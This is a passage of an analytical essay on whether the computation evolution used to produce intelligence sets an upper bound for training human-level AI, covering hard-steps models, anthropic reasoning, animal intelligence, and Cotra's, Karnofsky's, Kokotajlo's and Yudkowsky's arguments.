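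In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) objects to an earlier version of this reasoning by the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter argued that the existence of life on Earth has a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, so it can't favour either hypothesis. Whitmire replies that this ignores the problem of old evidence, which is that facts people already know have a probability of 1 yet can still support theories. For example, astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and it still counted in favour of general relativity. The objection is fair if the only reason for setting the probability to 1 is that people already know the fact. But Brewer and colleagues calculate how likely it was that anyone would exist, rather than setting that probability to 1, and still find that existence is weak evidence.

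### What the timing of evolution can show

In 1983 Carter noticed that intelligence took roughly as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by current estimates the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took far less time, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it probably takes far more, and that nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it usually does so fairly late in the habitable period.

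In Carter's model, the ancestors of an intelligent species must pass through several "hard steps", each of which takes longer on average than the planet stays habitable. If a step takes β years on average and is equally likely to happen in any year, its chance of happening within a much shorter time t is about t/β. The chance of completing n such steps in order is then proportional to t^n.

The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed spend about the same time on each of the three hardest locks, because anyone who had spent much longer on one of them would have run out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

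Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the history of a successful planet, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. If the planet is habitable for a time T and there are n hard steps, the average gap is T/(n + 1). With 5.5 billion habitable years and 1.1 billion remaining, that suggests four hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report published estimates of four and of five to six, and one analysis in which as many as 12 are compatible with the data. If there were many more, humans would have evolved surprisingly early. With seven hard steps, (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would complete them with at least 1.1 billion years left. With a hundred, about two in ten billion would.

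The dates limit the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. As they increased the average waits without limit, the probability of the observed dates levelled off above zero, so a wait of 10^100 years fits the dates about as well as one of 10^12. They conclude that the average waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends partly on their starting assumption, which treats every order of magnitude within a very wide range as equally likely and so gives extreme waits considerable weight before the model uses any dates.

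Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would arrive late if it was easy to evolve. They suggest that the reason was a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history to date. Complex cells and animals probably could not have evolved during the first 52 per cent of that history. On this account, low oxygen caused much of the delay, so the delay is not evidence that intelligence is a rare design that took a long search to find.

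They also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other origins may have died out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have kept rivals from getting started. For example, many biologists thought complex cells had only once turned captured photosynthetic bacteria into permanent parts of themselves, over a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired such structures separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised a second origin.

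Mills and colleagues weaken an argument that the steps were hard, but they don't show that the steps were easy or claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The rise of oxygen may also have needed luck, but that wouldn't increase the computation a simulation needs, since programmers can choose the atmosphere it starts with.

The origin of life has the best timing evidence of any step. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) compares the hypotheses that life starts quickly or slowly on planets like Earth, allowing for the possibility that slow starters never produce observers. If the biosphere lasts for T and life appears within t, then for dates like the Earth's the odds in favour of a quick start are at least T/2t. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after the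 oceans formed. With a biosphere lasting 5.3 billion years, that gives odds of at least 5.3/(2 × 0.2), or about 13 to 1, though Kipping warns that the date may not hold up. Brewer and colleagues find that the early start does not rule out a very low rate of life arising. The disagreement matters more to astronomers than to AI developers, because developing AI does not require creating life first.

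### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that observers' ancestors took every necessary step, but not that any other lineage did. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose one theory implies that echolocation evolves on every planet with observers, and another that it evolves on 1 per cent of them. People would exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth favours the first theory by 100 to 1. Intelligence in animals outside the human line is the same kind of evidence.

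The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows split from those of mammals about 320 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, have cognitive abilities similar to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Elephants, whose ancestors split from those of humans about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

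Cuttlefish have something like memory for particular events. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which the same cue led to different outcomes in different settings. After a delay, the animals could choose correctly only by recalling where and under what conditions they had learned about the cue. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the structure that mammals use for such memories. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, lead largely solitary, short lives. Flexible behaviour therefore evolved without a mammal's brain structure or a primate's social life.

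Several lineages on one planet have evolved from a simple nervous system to a brain like a crow's, which would be unlikely if this had required an extraordinary accident. This is the best evidence for premise 2 that doesn't depend on SIA. Its strength depends on how alike these kinds of intelligence are. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the idea that mammals, birds and octopuses each evolved the same general-purpose computing capacity and differ mainly in how much they have. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. An octopus may likewise be intelligent in ways that evolution could not extend to human-level thought.

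The lineages also share any luck that came before they split. All of them inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes seem to have evolved independently many times, yet all of them use opsin proteins and some regulatory genes that were already present in a common ancestor. In the same way, some equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor could have made later intelligence possible. Crows, elephants and people might also have benefited from the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs, though it is harder to see how it would have helped octopuses.

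### From apes to people

Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so convergent evolution gives no evidence about how hard it is to evolve from a crow's intelligence to a person's. The lack of a second case does not show that this step is hard either. People have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and researchers still debate whether they drove the Neanderthals extinct. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most observers will belong to the only intelligent species they know of, even where intelligence evolves easily.

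Language may have been a late stroke of luck. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the genetic code and symbolic language were the two exceptionally hard thresholds. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. For example, the first person to use a word gains little from it if nobody else understands it. This gives a reason why language would be hard to evolve, but Prokopenko and colleagues don't estimate how many planets would fail to produce it.

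In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil suggested that the change from apes to people was too quick to be a hard step, though he was unsure. The chance of so short a wait is about 1 in 200 if there were five hard steps altogether and this one needed an ancestor like the one people shared with chimpanzees 6 million years ago. But a species could have been ready for the step long before it happened, so the wait may have been longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in those 6 million years.

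*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), builds a theory on that one remaining step. It proposes that human intelligence has a "hard" module, which appeared by luck, and an "easy" module, which natural selection then improved quickly. It suggests that the most recent prerequisite was hands, which it dates to 100 million years ago. Assuming five hard steps, as before, the chance of waiting 100 million years or less is about 9 per cent, so the timing is not a serious objection.

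The essay's reason for believing in the hard module is weaker. The essay compares designing a general intelligence to solving NP-complete problems, for which every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. A reader objected that such a problem may still be manageable at the size needed for human-level intelligence, and the essay's author agreed. If the theory is right anyway, evolution's success doesn't show what a search can find with 10^41 operations, and developers would have to copy the hard module from the brain instead of creating it from scratch.

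### How much luck would add to the budget

Erdil's main worry was that the multiplier N might have no upper limit. In an infinite universe, some planet would produce observers however large N was, which could make the evolution anchor useless as a bound. One reader replied that running N separate histories is much less useful than running one history for N times as long. Natural evolution has to stop when its star makes the planet uninhabitable, but a simulation can continue for as long as the computer runs, and a long run keeps the steps already completed.

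Erdil estimated how much a longer run would help. From Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilisations arise, he inferred that it might take as many as 10^20 planets to produce one such civilisation in ten billion years. If evolution must pass n hard steps, its chance of success is proportional to t^n, so a run 10^(20/n) times as long would have roughly even odds. With n = 10, which he took as Hanson's best estimate, the run has to be only 100 times as long. The computation needed then rises from 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP, whereas simulating 10^20 separate histories would take 10^61. The table gives the increase for other numbers of steps.

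| Hard steps | Increase in the length of a single run | Budget, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 4 | 10^5 | 10^46 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 10^45 |
| 10 | 10^2 | 10^43 |

Most estimates suggest four to six steps, which gives a correction of three to five orders of magnitude. These are the smallest corrections compatible with odds of one in 10^20, because they assume that the steps were equally hard. If a single step accounts for a factor of 10^18, the run has to be about 10^18 times as long, however many other steps there were. The dates of the steps can't show whether they were equally hard, just as a successful lock-picker's times don't show which lock was the hardest. The figure of 10^20 is also uncertain, because it comes from a theory about why we see no aliens.

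The computation needed also depends on when the luck occurred. Luck before the first nervous systems adds nothing if engineers can start with artificial neurons that do everything important that real ones do. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but might still miss something that matters. If the luck came later, engineers could save the state of the simulated world and rerun only the stretch that went wrong. The last 6 million years are a hundredth of the time since nervous systems appeared, so simulating them would take about 10^39 FLOP at Cotra's rate. If one attempt in 100 at that stretch succeeded, the reruns would only double the original amount of computation. If one in a million did, they would take 10^45 FLOP. The engineers would also need the technique to recognise which simulated animals were worth saving.

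### Which kinds of luck remain possible

Anyone who accepts SIA can dismiss Hard Intelligence. Everyone else has to consider particular kinds of luck, some of which now look unlikely. If evolution had depended on hundreds of separate accidents, each expected to take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime, people would almost certainly have arrived much closer to the end of that lifetime. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed a freak event to get from simple nervous systems to brains like those of crows, unless several lineages inherited the same hidden advantage.

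Evolution may still have depended on a single lucky accident, either on the way from apes to people or in the design of the earliest neurons. Shulman and Bostrom describe another possibility that we could not detect from the dates. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare type could develop into a human-level brain, and whichever type appeared first would fill all the niches. Planets that happened to get the right type would have the same timeline as planets where intelligence was easy to evolve. On the others, evolution would never produce a human-level brain, however long it ran. A laboratory could therefore use 10^41 operations on a faithful simulation of evolution and get nothing more intelligent than an octopus. It would then have to start again, perhaps many times, or work out what was wrong with the nervous system it had.

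## Whether a bound set by evolution applies to other methods

Suppose 10^41 operations is a fair estimate for evolution and luck adds little to it. A laboratory with the same budget would almost certainly run something other than evolution, such as gradient descent on an enormous neural network. According to premise 3, the budget would still be enough.

A bound set by evolution doesn't automatically apply to other methods, as sorting shows. A computer can put a million names in alphabetical order with about 20 million comparisons if it uses merge sort, which orders small groups and then merges them. Bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, can take 500 billion. Someone who sees a machine finish after 20 million comparisons learns that 20 million are enough, but they may still need 25,000 times as many if bubble sort is the only method they know. Other methods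 fail however much computation they use. For example, a method that can only fit straight lines will never fit the points of a circle.

Discussions of the evolution anchor often merge three claims about a budget of 10^41 operations:

- some method, known or unknown, can produce human-level AI with it;
- a method that people already know can do so;
- people who had the budget would find such a method in time.

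If premises 1 and 2 hold, evolution proves that some method is enough, so the minimum computation needed across all possible methods is at most 10^41. The minimum across known methods can't be lower than the minimum across all methods, and it may be far higher, or infinite if no known method would work. To show that a known method is enough, someone has to run evolution itself or find evidence that another known method does at least as well. Whether people would find a method in time is a forecast about research and depends on how long they have.

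### Cotra's probabilities

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out a design. She divided her probability among six hypotheses. Three assume a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as a human brain, and they differ in the "horizon", which is how long a model must act before its performance can be judged. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and might be years for learning a profession.

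| Hypothesis | What training resembles | Median FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain growing up, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
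| Long horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | something that takes more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

She could imagine someone defending 25 per cent for the last row, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50.

Cotra's confidence came partly from what AI had already achieved with small amounts of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At the rate she assumed, the animal kingdom performs that many operations in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were tiny and resembled jellyfish. AlphaStar's performance is good evidence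 that gradient descent can learn a particular skill with little computation, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the program played only one game and began by imitating records of human matches.

Cotra also saw ways to improve on a plain simulation of natural selection. The size of a wild population depends on how many animals its niche can support, so natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can still die in a flood, and designers could test directly for the behaviour they want. The amount of computation was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than any project could afford in 2020. It would be enough for a model more than 100 million times larger than existing ones, with much more training than current trends suggest it would need. Cotra doubted that even experts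 could confidently rule out success with that much computation, because most of them had never considered it. But their lack of experience is also a reason not to be confident of success.

Cotra's 90 per cent is higher than the probability she gives to 10^41 FLOP being enough. The evolution hypothesis covers a range of possible requirements with a median of 10^41, so about half of its 10 per cent lies above that figure. Adding the 10 per cent in the last row makes the chance of needing more than 10^41 at least 15 per cent. Cotra also assumed that researchers would have the right data and training environments. Hypotheses that need less computation than evolution account for 80 of the 90 points, and most of them extrapolate from existing neural networks. Someone who distrusted those extrapolations could not justify 90 per cent from the history of life alone.

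Cotra says the extrapolations could fail in two ways. Gradient descent might always get stuck at poor solutions, even when the network is capable of a good one. Or it might work, but only with a much larger model or much more training than she estimated. A laboratory could fix the second problem by adding computation, but that might not help with the first.

### A bound instead of a forecast

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's framework but still finds it useful for setting an upper bound on how much computation transformative AI could need. Once a laboratory can afford the computation for one laborious route to transformative AI, someone will probably take that route or a cheaper one. The bound still holds if the eventual method is nothing like the one Cotra described but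 needs less computation. It fails only if the laborious route doesn't work and nobody finds another.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* reduces the argument to the assumptions that compute will be the main bottleneck and that laboratories will not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both hold, a laboratory with as much compute as nature used could build human-level AI. Anyone who expects technique to be the limit rejects both assumptions, so the argument can't persuade them without further support. The post omits that support, explaining that Cotra's report provides it through many analogies, which are hard to condense.

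Some support comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to program what strong players understand about the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on large-scale search. Sutton thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. Evolution does both, in a sense, so his lesson suggests that a laboratory with enormous amounts of computation might not need much insight.

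But Sutton was comparing methods that people had already found. In his examples, the winning method in each field was general and used a lot of computation. That doesn't show that every general method keeps improving, or that the best one available at a given time would reach human-level intelligence with any particular computing budget.

### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude), tried to test the claim about known methods by imagining what people would do with the computation. In his scenario, every computer on Earth becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them. A project that actually took 10^23 FLOP, such as AlphaStar or OpenAI's language model GPT-3, could then use 10^35, a millionth of evolution's 10^41. Kokotajlo describes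 five things the researchers might build.

OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimates that it would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Giving it the same amount of practice at each of the 30,000 games in the online library Steam would take up to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. With the rest of the budget, it would talk to billions of people and learn to predict text, images and video. The hope is that such a large network would pick up general skills instead of learning each game separately.

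Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters, almost a million times as many as GPT-3, and learns from all the world's text, audio and video. Users write a library of functions for it, such as one that splits a vague question into precise ones. Programmers then combine many calls to the model into "bureaucracies" that can make and carry out plans. The laboratory runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copies and varies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations.

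Kokotajlo's estimate of 10^35 FLOP for this last stage is too low because, as a reader pointed out, he counted each call as a single token (a word or part of a word). If a call averages 1,000 tokens and each token takes two operations per parameter, the total is 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The laboratory could run only about 100 generations, and it's hard to say how much that would matter.

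Crystal Nights would evolve intelligent creatures in a planet-sized virtual world. It would have to use computation a million times more efficiently than Cotra thinks evolution did. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which he guesses would save one or two orders of magnitude. The designers could also let animals pass on parts of their trained brains to their young, reduce the food that large brains require, raise the mutation rate and prevent wasteful contests over antler size. They could scatter monoliths that dispense food to any animal that solves a puzzle. People bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild, and Kokotajlo expects breeding for intelligence to be similarly quick. The ideas are sensible, but he quantifies only the first, so most of the millionfold saving rests on his judgement. Starting with a large-brained animal also requires a working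 design for its brain.

Skunkworks would use the computation for engineering. For example, software would propose 1,000 variations of a rocket engine, test them in simulations a million times more detailed than today's, and improve them over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this would be a big deal. Even if it transformed technology, it could do so without producing human-level AI.

Neuromorph would simulate a scanned human brain, filling in plausible random details wherever the scan was not good enough. Simulating the brain with the Hodgkin-Huxley model of each neuron takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, or up to 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year. The researchers could therefore try 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations, adjusting the rules by which the neurons change until something intelligent appeared.

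### Why the projects might fail

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Neuromorph in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay. Simulating 100 *C. elegans* worms, which have 302 neurons each, for one day per generation over 100 generations would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost about three dollars at the time. Shah asked why nobody had managed this for worms if the approach has a good chance of working for people.

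Kokotajlo replied that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron. Every worm has the same neurons in the same places, so its genes could specify each one separately. A human genome is far too small to specify each neuron, so it has to rely on general rules, which a simulation might find more easily. This would explain some of the difference, but Shah noted that even if worms were 100 times harder than he had assumed, the experiment would cost only 300 dollars. Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph a better than even chance, though he thought it the least likely of the five to succeed.

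Shah's broader concern was that the plan leaves too much unspecified. Researchers would have to decide how the neurons connect, how signals enter the brain and which neurons receive them. Guessing would probably produce gibberish, and searching through all the possibilities would quickly use up the available computation. Either more computation or a better understanding of brains would help, but the understanding could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. However, a former neuroscientist in the same discussion felt confident that Blue Brain, an existing brain-modelling project, could succeed with a trillion times more computation.

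Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent probability that transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2020 in his story. He would have said 99 per cent had he not allowed for unknown problems and other people's opinions. Cotra's distribution gives about 50 per cent, since its median is roughly 10^35. At first Kokotajlo could think of only one reason all the projects would fail, that intelligence might need some special mental structure that only an even larger blind search could find.

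He later added that the scaling laws, the regular relationships between a neural network's performance and its size and length of training, might break. LSTMs, an older type of network, had arguably stopped following them. He guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that the laws would break within the next six orders of magnitude of compute. If they did, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and perhaps OmegaStar too, but he expected the other projects to be affected less.

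The five projects could fail for the same reasons, so having five is less reassuring than it would be if their outcomes were independent. If they were independent and each project had an even chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 per cent of the time. But OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both depend on large networks continuing to improve, and Crystal Nights and Neuromorph both depend on someone choosing a set of possible brains that includes an intelligent one.

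Kokotajlo considers it obvious that enough computation would produce transformative AI, and thinks the only question is how much. One of his reasons is that neural networks are "universal function approximators", meaning that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very wide class as closely as desired. This implies that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent would find them with 10^35 operations or any other number.

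### Whether the comparison means anything

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objects to estimating AI's needs from biology at all. The essay is a dialogue with imaginary forecasters, including someone on the internet in about 2006 who has calculated that evolution used 10^43 operations. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that evolution and AI use computation just as differently. He thinks people take the comparison seriously only because they don't know the details of how either one uses it.

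In Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of AI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but nobody can graph the other two. Evolution provides one data point, for a process that knew nothing. People need less computation as they learn more, so Yudkowsky considered 10^43 a predictable overestimate. He is confident that a good enough engineer could build a mind that does fewer operations per second than the brain. In one second, a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast computer can imitate many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn. The reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

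None of this is evidence against evolution's total as an upper bound. If a good design needs far less computation than evolution used, a laboratory with 10^41 operations has more than it needs, provided that it knows the design. Karnofsky made this point in his reply to Yudkowsky. He thought it reasonable to reject 10^43 as a best guess, but found it hard to see how it could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

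He replied that for him to take the comparison with energy seriously, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and begin succeeding at tasks like vision and speech recognition as its power use approached the brain's. He thought that computation did follow this pattern. This is a fair reason to treat computation and energy differently, but a pattern seen in neural networks up to a certain size is evidence about neural networks, and the total computation evolution used adds little to that evidence.

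Yudkowsky makes a better objection when his imaginary opponents ask whether their estimate is at least a soft upper bound. He replies that this assumes their architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later evidence counts against this suspicion. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. But he was right that the estimate is an upper bound only if the architecture works.

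Yudkowsky's opponents object that if their estimate is predictably too high, it must be an upper bound, and if it isn't an upper bound, he can't know that it is too high. He grants that "there's some justice to that", but he conceded more than he needed to, because the two criticisms concern different claims. The best method people will ever find may need far fewer than 10^41 operations, even if the best method they know today may not work with any number of them.

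### Methods that stop improving

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply applied the same reasoning to the bound set by evolution. The commenter thought one could coherently believe that neural networks will improve more and more slowly as they grow and never reach human-level intelligence. Evolution's success doesn't contradict this, because it sets a bound on the computation evolution needs, not on what an unrelated method needs. The commenter also expected each increase in size to be less promising than the last. If a model with 10^11 parameters fails, one with 10^16 might well succeed, but if a model with 10^26 fails, there is less reason to expect much from one with 10^31.

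Older methods did stop improving. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Today a developer with enough computation for 107 models would probably train one large model. In 2007, wider neural networks didn't help much and deeper ones failed to train properly. The contestants already believed in learning from large amounts of data, much as Sutton recommends, but they had no standard way to use much more computation to get much better results.

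Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years. Yudkowsky objects that if this were all they did, the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because those techniques couldn't have used the extra computation. How well a method uses its current amount of computation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would use fifteen orders of magnitude more.

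*Simplified bio-anchors* gives a similar warning. Its author expects laboratories to be about as efficient as nature by the time they have as much computation as nature used. But if that takes twenty years, the author would find it "wild" for today's algorithms, which people designed for much smaller budgets, to be nearly as efficient. On this view, the bound applies to methods researchers will develop as their budgets grow, but may not apply to current ones.

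Another commenter defended using evolution's total to make forecasts even about unrelated methods. In computer science, finding a slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and later improvements from 10^40 steps to 10^30 are routine. If 10^43 operations are enough and 10^23 are not, a reasonable first guess is that 10^33 would have an even chance of succeeding. Each of the twenty orders of magnitude in that range then has a 5 per cent chance of containing the amount required. If evolution had needed 10^63, there would be forty orders of magnitude, each with a 2.5 per cent chance. Evolution's total would therefore affect a forecast even if nobody ever came close to using that much computation.

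This is a sensible way to guess when one knows nothing else. But it assumes that the amount of computation needed is below the upper limit, and the critic argued that for neural networks it may not be. The commenter was also thinking mainly of tasks such as finding routes through networks, where a computer scientist can state exactly what counts as a solution. Nobody can yet define general intelligence that precisely.

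The discussion also covered whether a bound is useful when nobody can reach it. If governments banned any training run more than ten times larger than the largest so far, and someone then proved that a run 100 times larger would produce human-level AI, people should expect human-level AI sooner than they did before the proof, because research can often reduce the computation needed by the missing factor of ten. The critic accepted that tenfold reductions are common. But reductions of many orders of magnitude usually come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, and a proof about the old kind is little help in estimating how much computation the new one will need.

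### Running evolution itself

The most direct reply to the critic is that if neural networks stop improving, a laboratory with enough computation can run evolution instead. Yudkowsky himself suggests that if someone had given researchers a "hypercomputer" in 1960, their quickest way to AI might have been a huge evolutionary tournament among computer programs, using 10^43 operations. He adds that gradient descent has since reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and that further discoveries will bring it closer to the computation of a single brain. He offers this only as a less misleading way to think for people who insist on using biological numbers. But if he is right, researchers have known since 1960 of a method that would produce AI given enough computation.

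Whether the bound set by evolution applies to other methods depends on what counts as knowing evolution's method. People know how natural selection works in general, but to run it they also have to choose how genes encode a body and brain, what kinds of brain are possible, and what the surrounding world is like. If the range of possible brains is too narrow, it may contain nothing intelligent, and if it is too broad, the search may never find an intelligent one. The history of life shows that one set of choices worked. An evolutionary tournament among computer programs uses different choices, so evolution's success doesn't guarantee that the tournament would succeed.

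Copying nature's choices more faithfully would mean simulating more of the natural environment, which could take far more than 10^41 operations. Engineers might try to save computation by starting late. *Simplified bio-anchors* considers three shorter histories:

- recent human evolution, with 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals;
- the whole evolution of *Homo sapiens*, with 100,000 generations of a million;
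- a longer stretch of mammalian evolution, with a million generations of a billion.

A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. If every individual needed that much, the three histories would take 10^31, 10^35 and 10^39 FLOP, the low ends of the ranges in the post. All three totals are well below 10^41, but the histories begin with a brain that had already taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The laboratory would have to copy that brain from an animal or evolve it first.

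### Finding a method on the way

A laboratory with 10^41 operations doesn't have to choose its method in advance. With a thousandth of that compute, it could do a trillion training runs of 10^26 FLOP each to compare architectures and training methods, perhaps with an automated search proposing new ones. Its researchers could also study the human brain, a working example of what they are trying to build. If they copied it closely, the result would still be human-level AI, though they would not have built intelligence from scratch.

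These advantages make it much more likely that people would find a method than that they already know one. But small runs can mislead, because an architecture that does well at 10^26 FLOP may stop improving at 10^30, and the only sure way to find out is to train it at 10^30. The researchers would also need good training tasks. One reader of Karnofsky's reply observed that developers of language models were lucky, because the world contained a vast supply of text and predicting the next word turned out to be a useful task. It is less obvious what a model should practise, or how to score it, if the goal is to discover new science or manage a company for ten years. Another reader replied that developers could pay thousands of people to design such tasks, and that a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less data anyway. Both may be true, but designing better tasks and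 finding a more efficient way to learn are improvements in technique.

Karnofsky's version of the bound allows for this kind of work. He doesn't believe that the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI, but he thinks something fairly similar is a strong contender. He bases the bound on having both enough computation for a brute-force approach and decades to develop new ideas and training environments. How a laboratory gets its computation therefore matters. If it received 10^41 operations tomorrow, it would have to begin with today's methods. Kokotajlo's researchers had almost five years with their faster computers, and in Cotra's forecast, budgets grow over most of a century while thousands of researchers try to find something better.

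## How evolution's search compares with machine learning

People who expect researchers to find something better than a rerun of evolution usually believe that evolution searched badly. One method can beat another by reaching the same competence with fewer operations, fewer trials (candidates built and tested) or less data about the world. A method may do better on one measure and worse on another. For example, an engineer who runs long calculations before building each prototype saves trials but may use more operations. A laboratory can train a language model in a single run, but the training uses far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

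The budget is 10^41 operations, so only the first measure directly shows whether a laboratory has enough computation. Producing trials and data also uses part of that budget, and could use a very large amount in a simulated world.

### What blind search could find

The simplest search tries candidates at random until one works. On average, a random candidate hits a target of n bits once in 2^n attempts. If building and testing a candidate took a single operation, a search with 10^41 operations could expect to find a target of at most about 136 bits, since 10^41 is about 2^136. Each letter of DNA carries two bits, so 136 bits specify 68 letters, while the human genome has about three billion.

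Many different genomes would produce an intelligent animal, so the search would not have to get every letter of DNA right. If one random stretch of DNA in a thousand could serve as any given gene, which is a generous assumption, specifying each gene would take about 10 bits. Blind search could then find only 13 working genes at once, whereas people have about 20,000.

A count of animals leads to the same conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, which corresponds to 100 to 133 bits. Baum used it to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom point out that he considered only one planet, but allowing for luck across many planets would raise the limit surprisingly little. With 10^41 attempts on each of 10^24 planets, it would rise from 136 bits to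 216, or 108 letters of DNA.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a more sophisticated search in 1973. It runs every possible program side by side and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of program length. If some program of n bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds the solution after about 2^n × t steps. When a computer can check the answer, no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, although the constant can be enormous.

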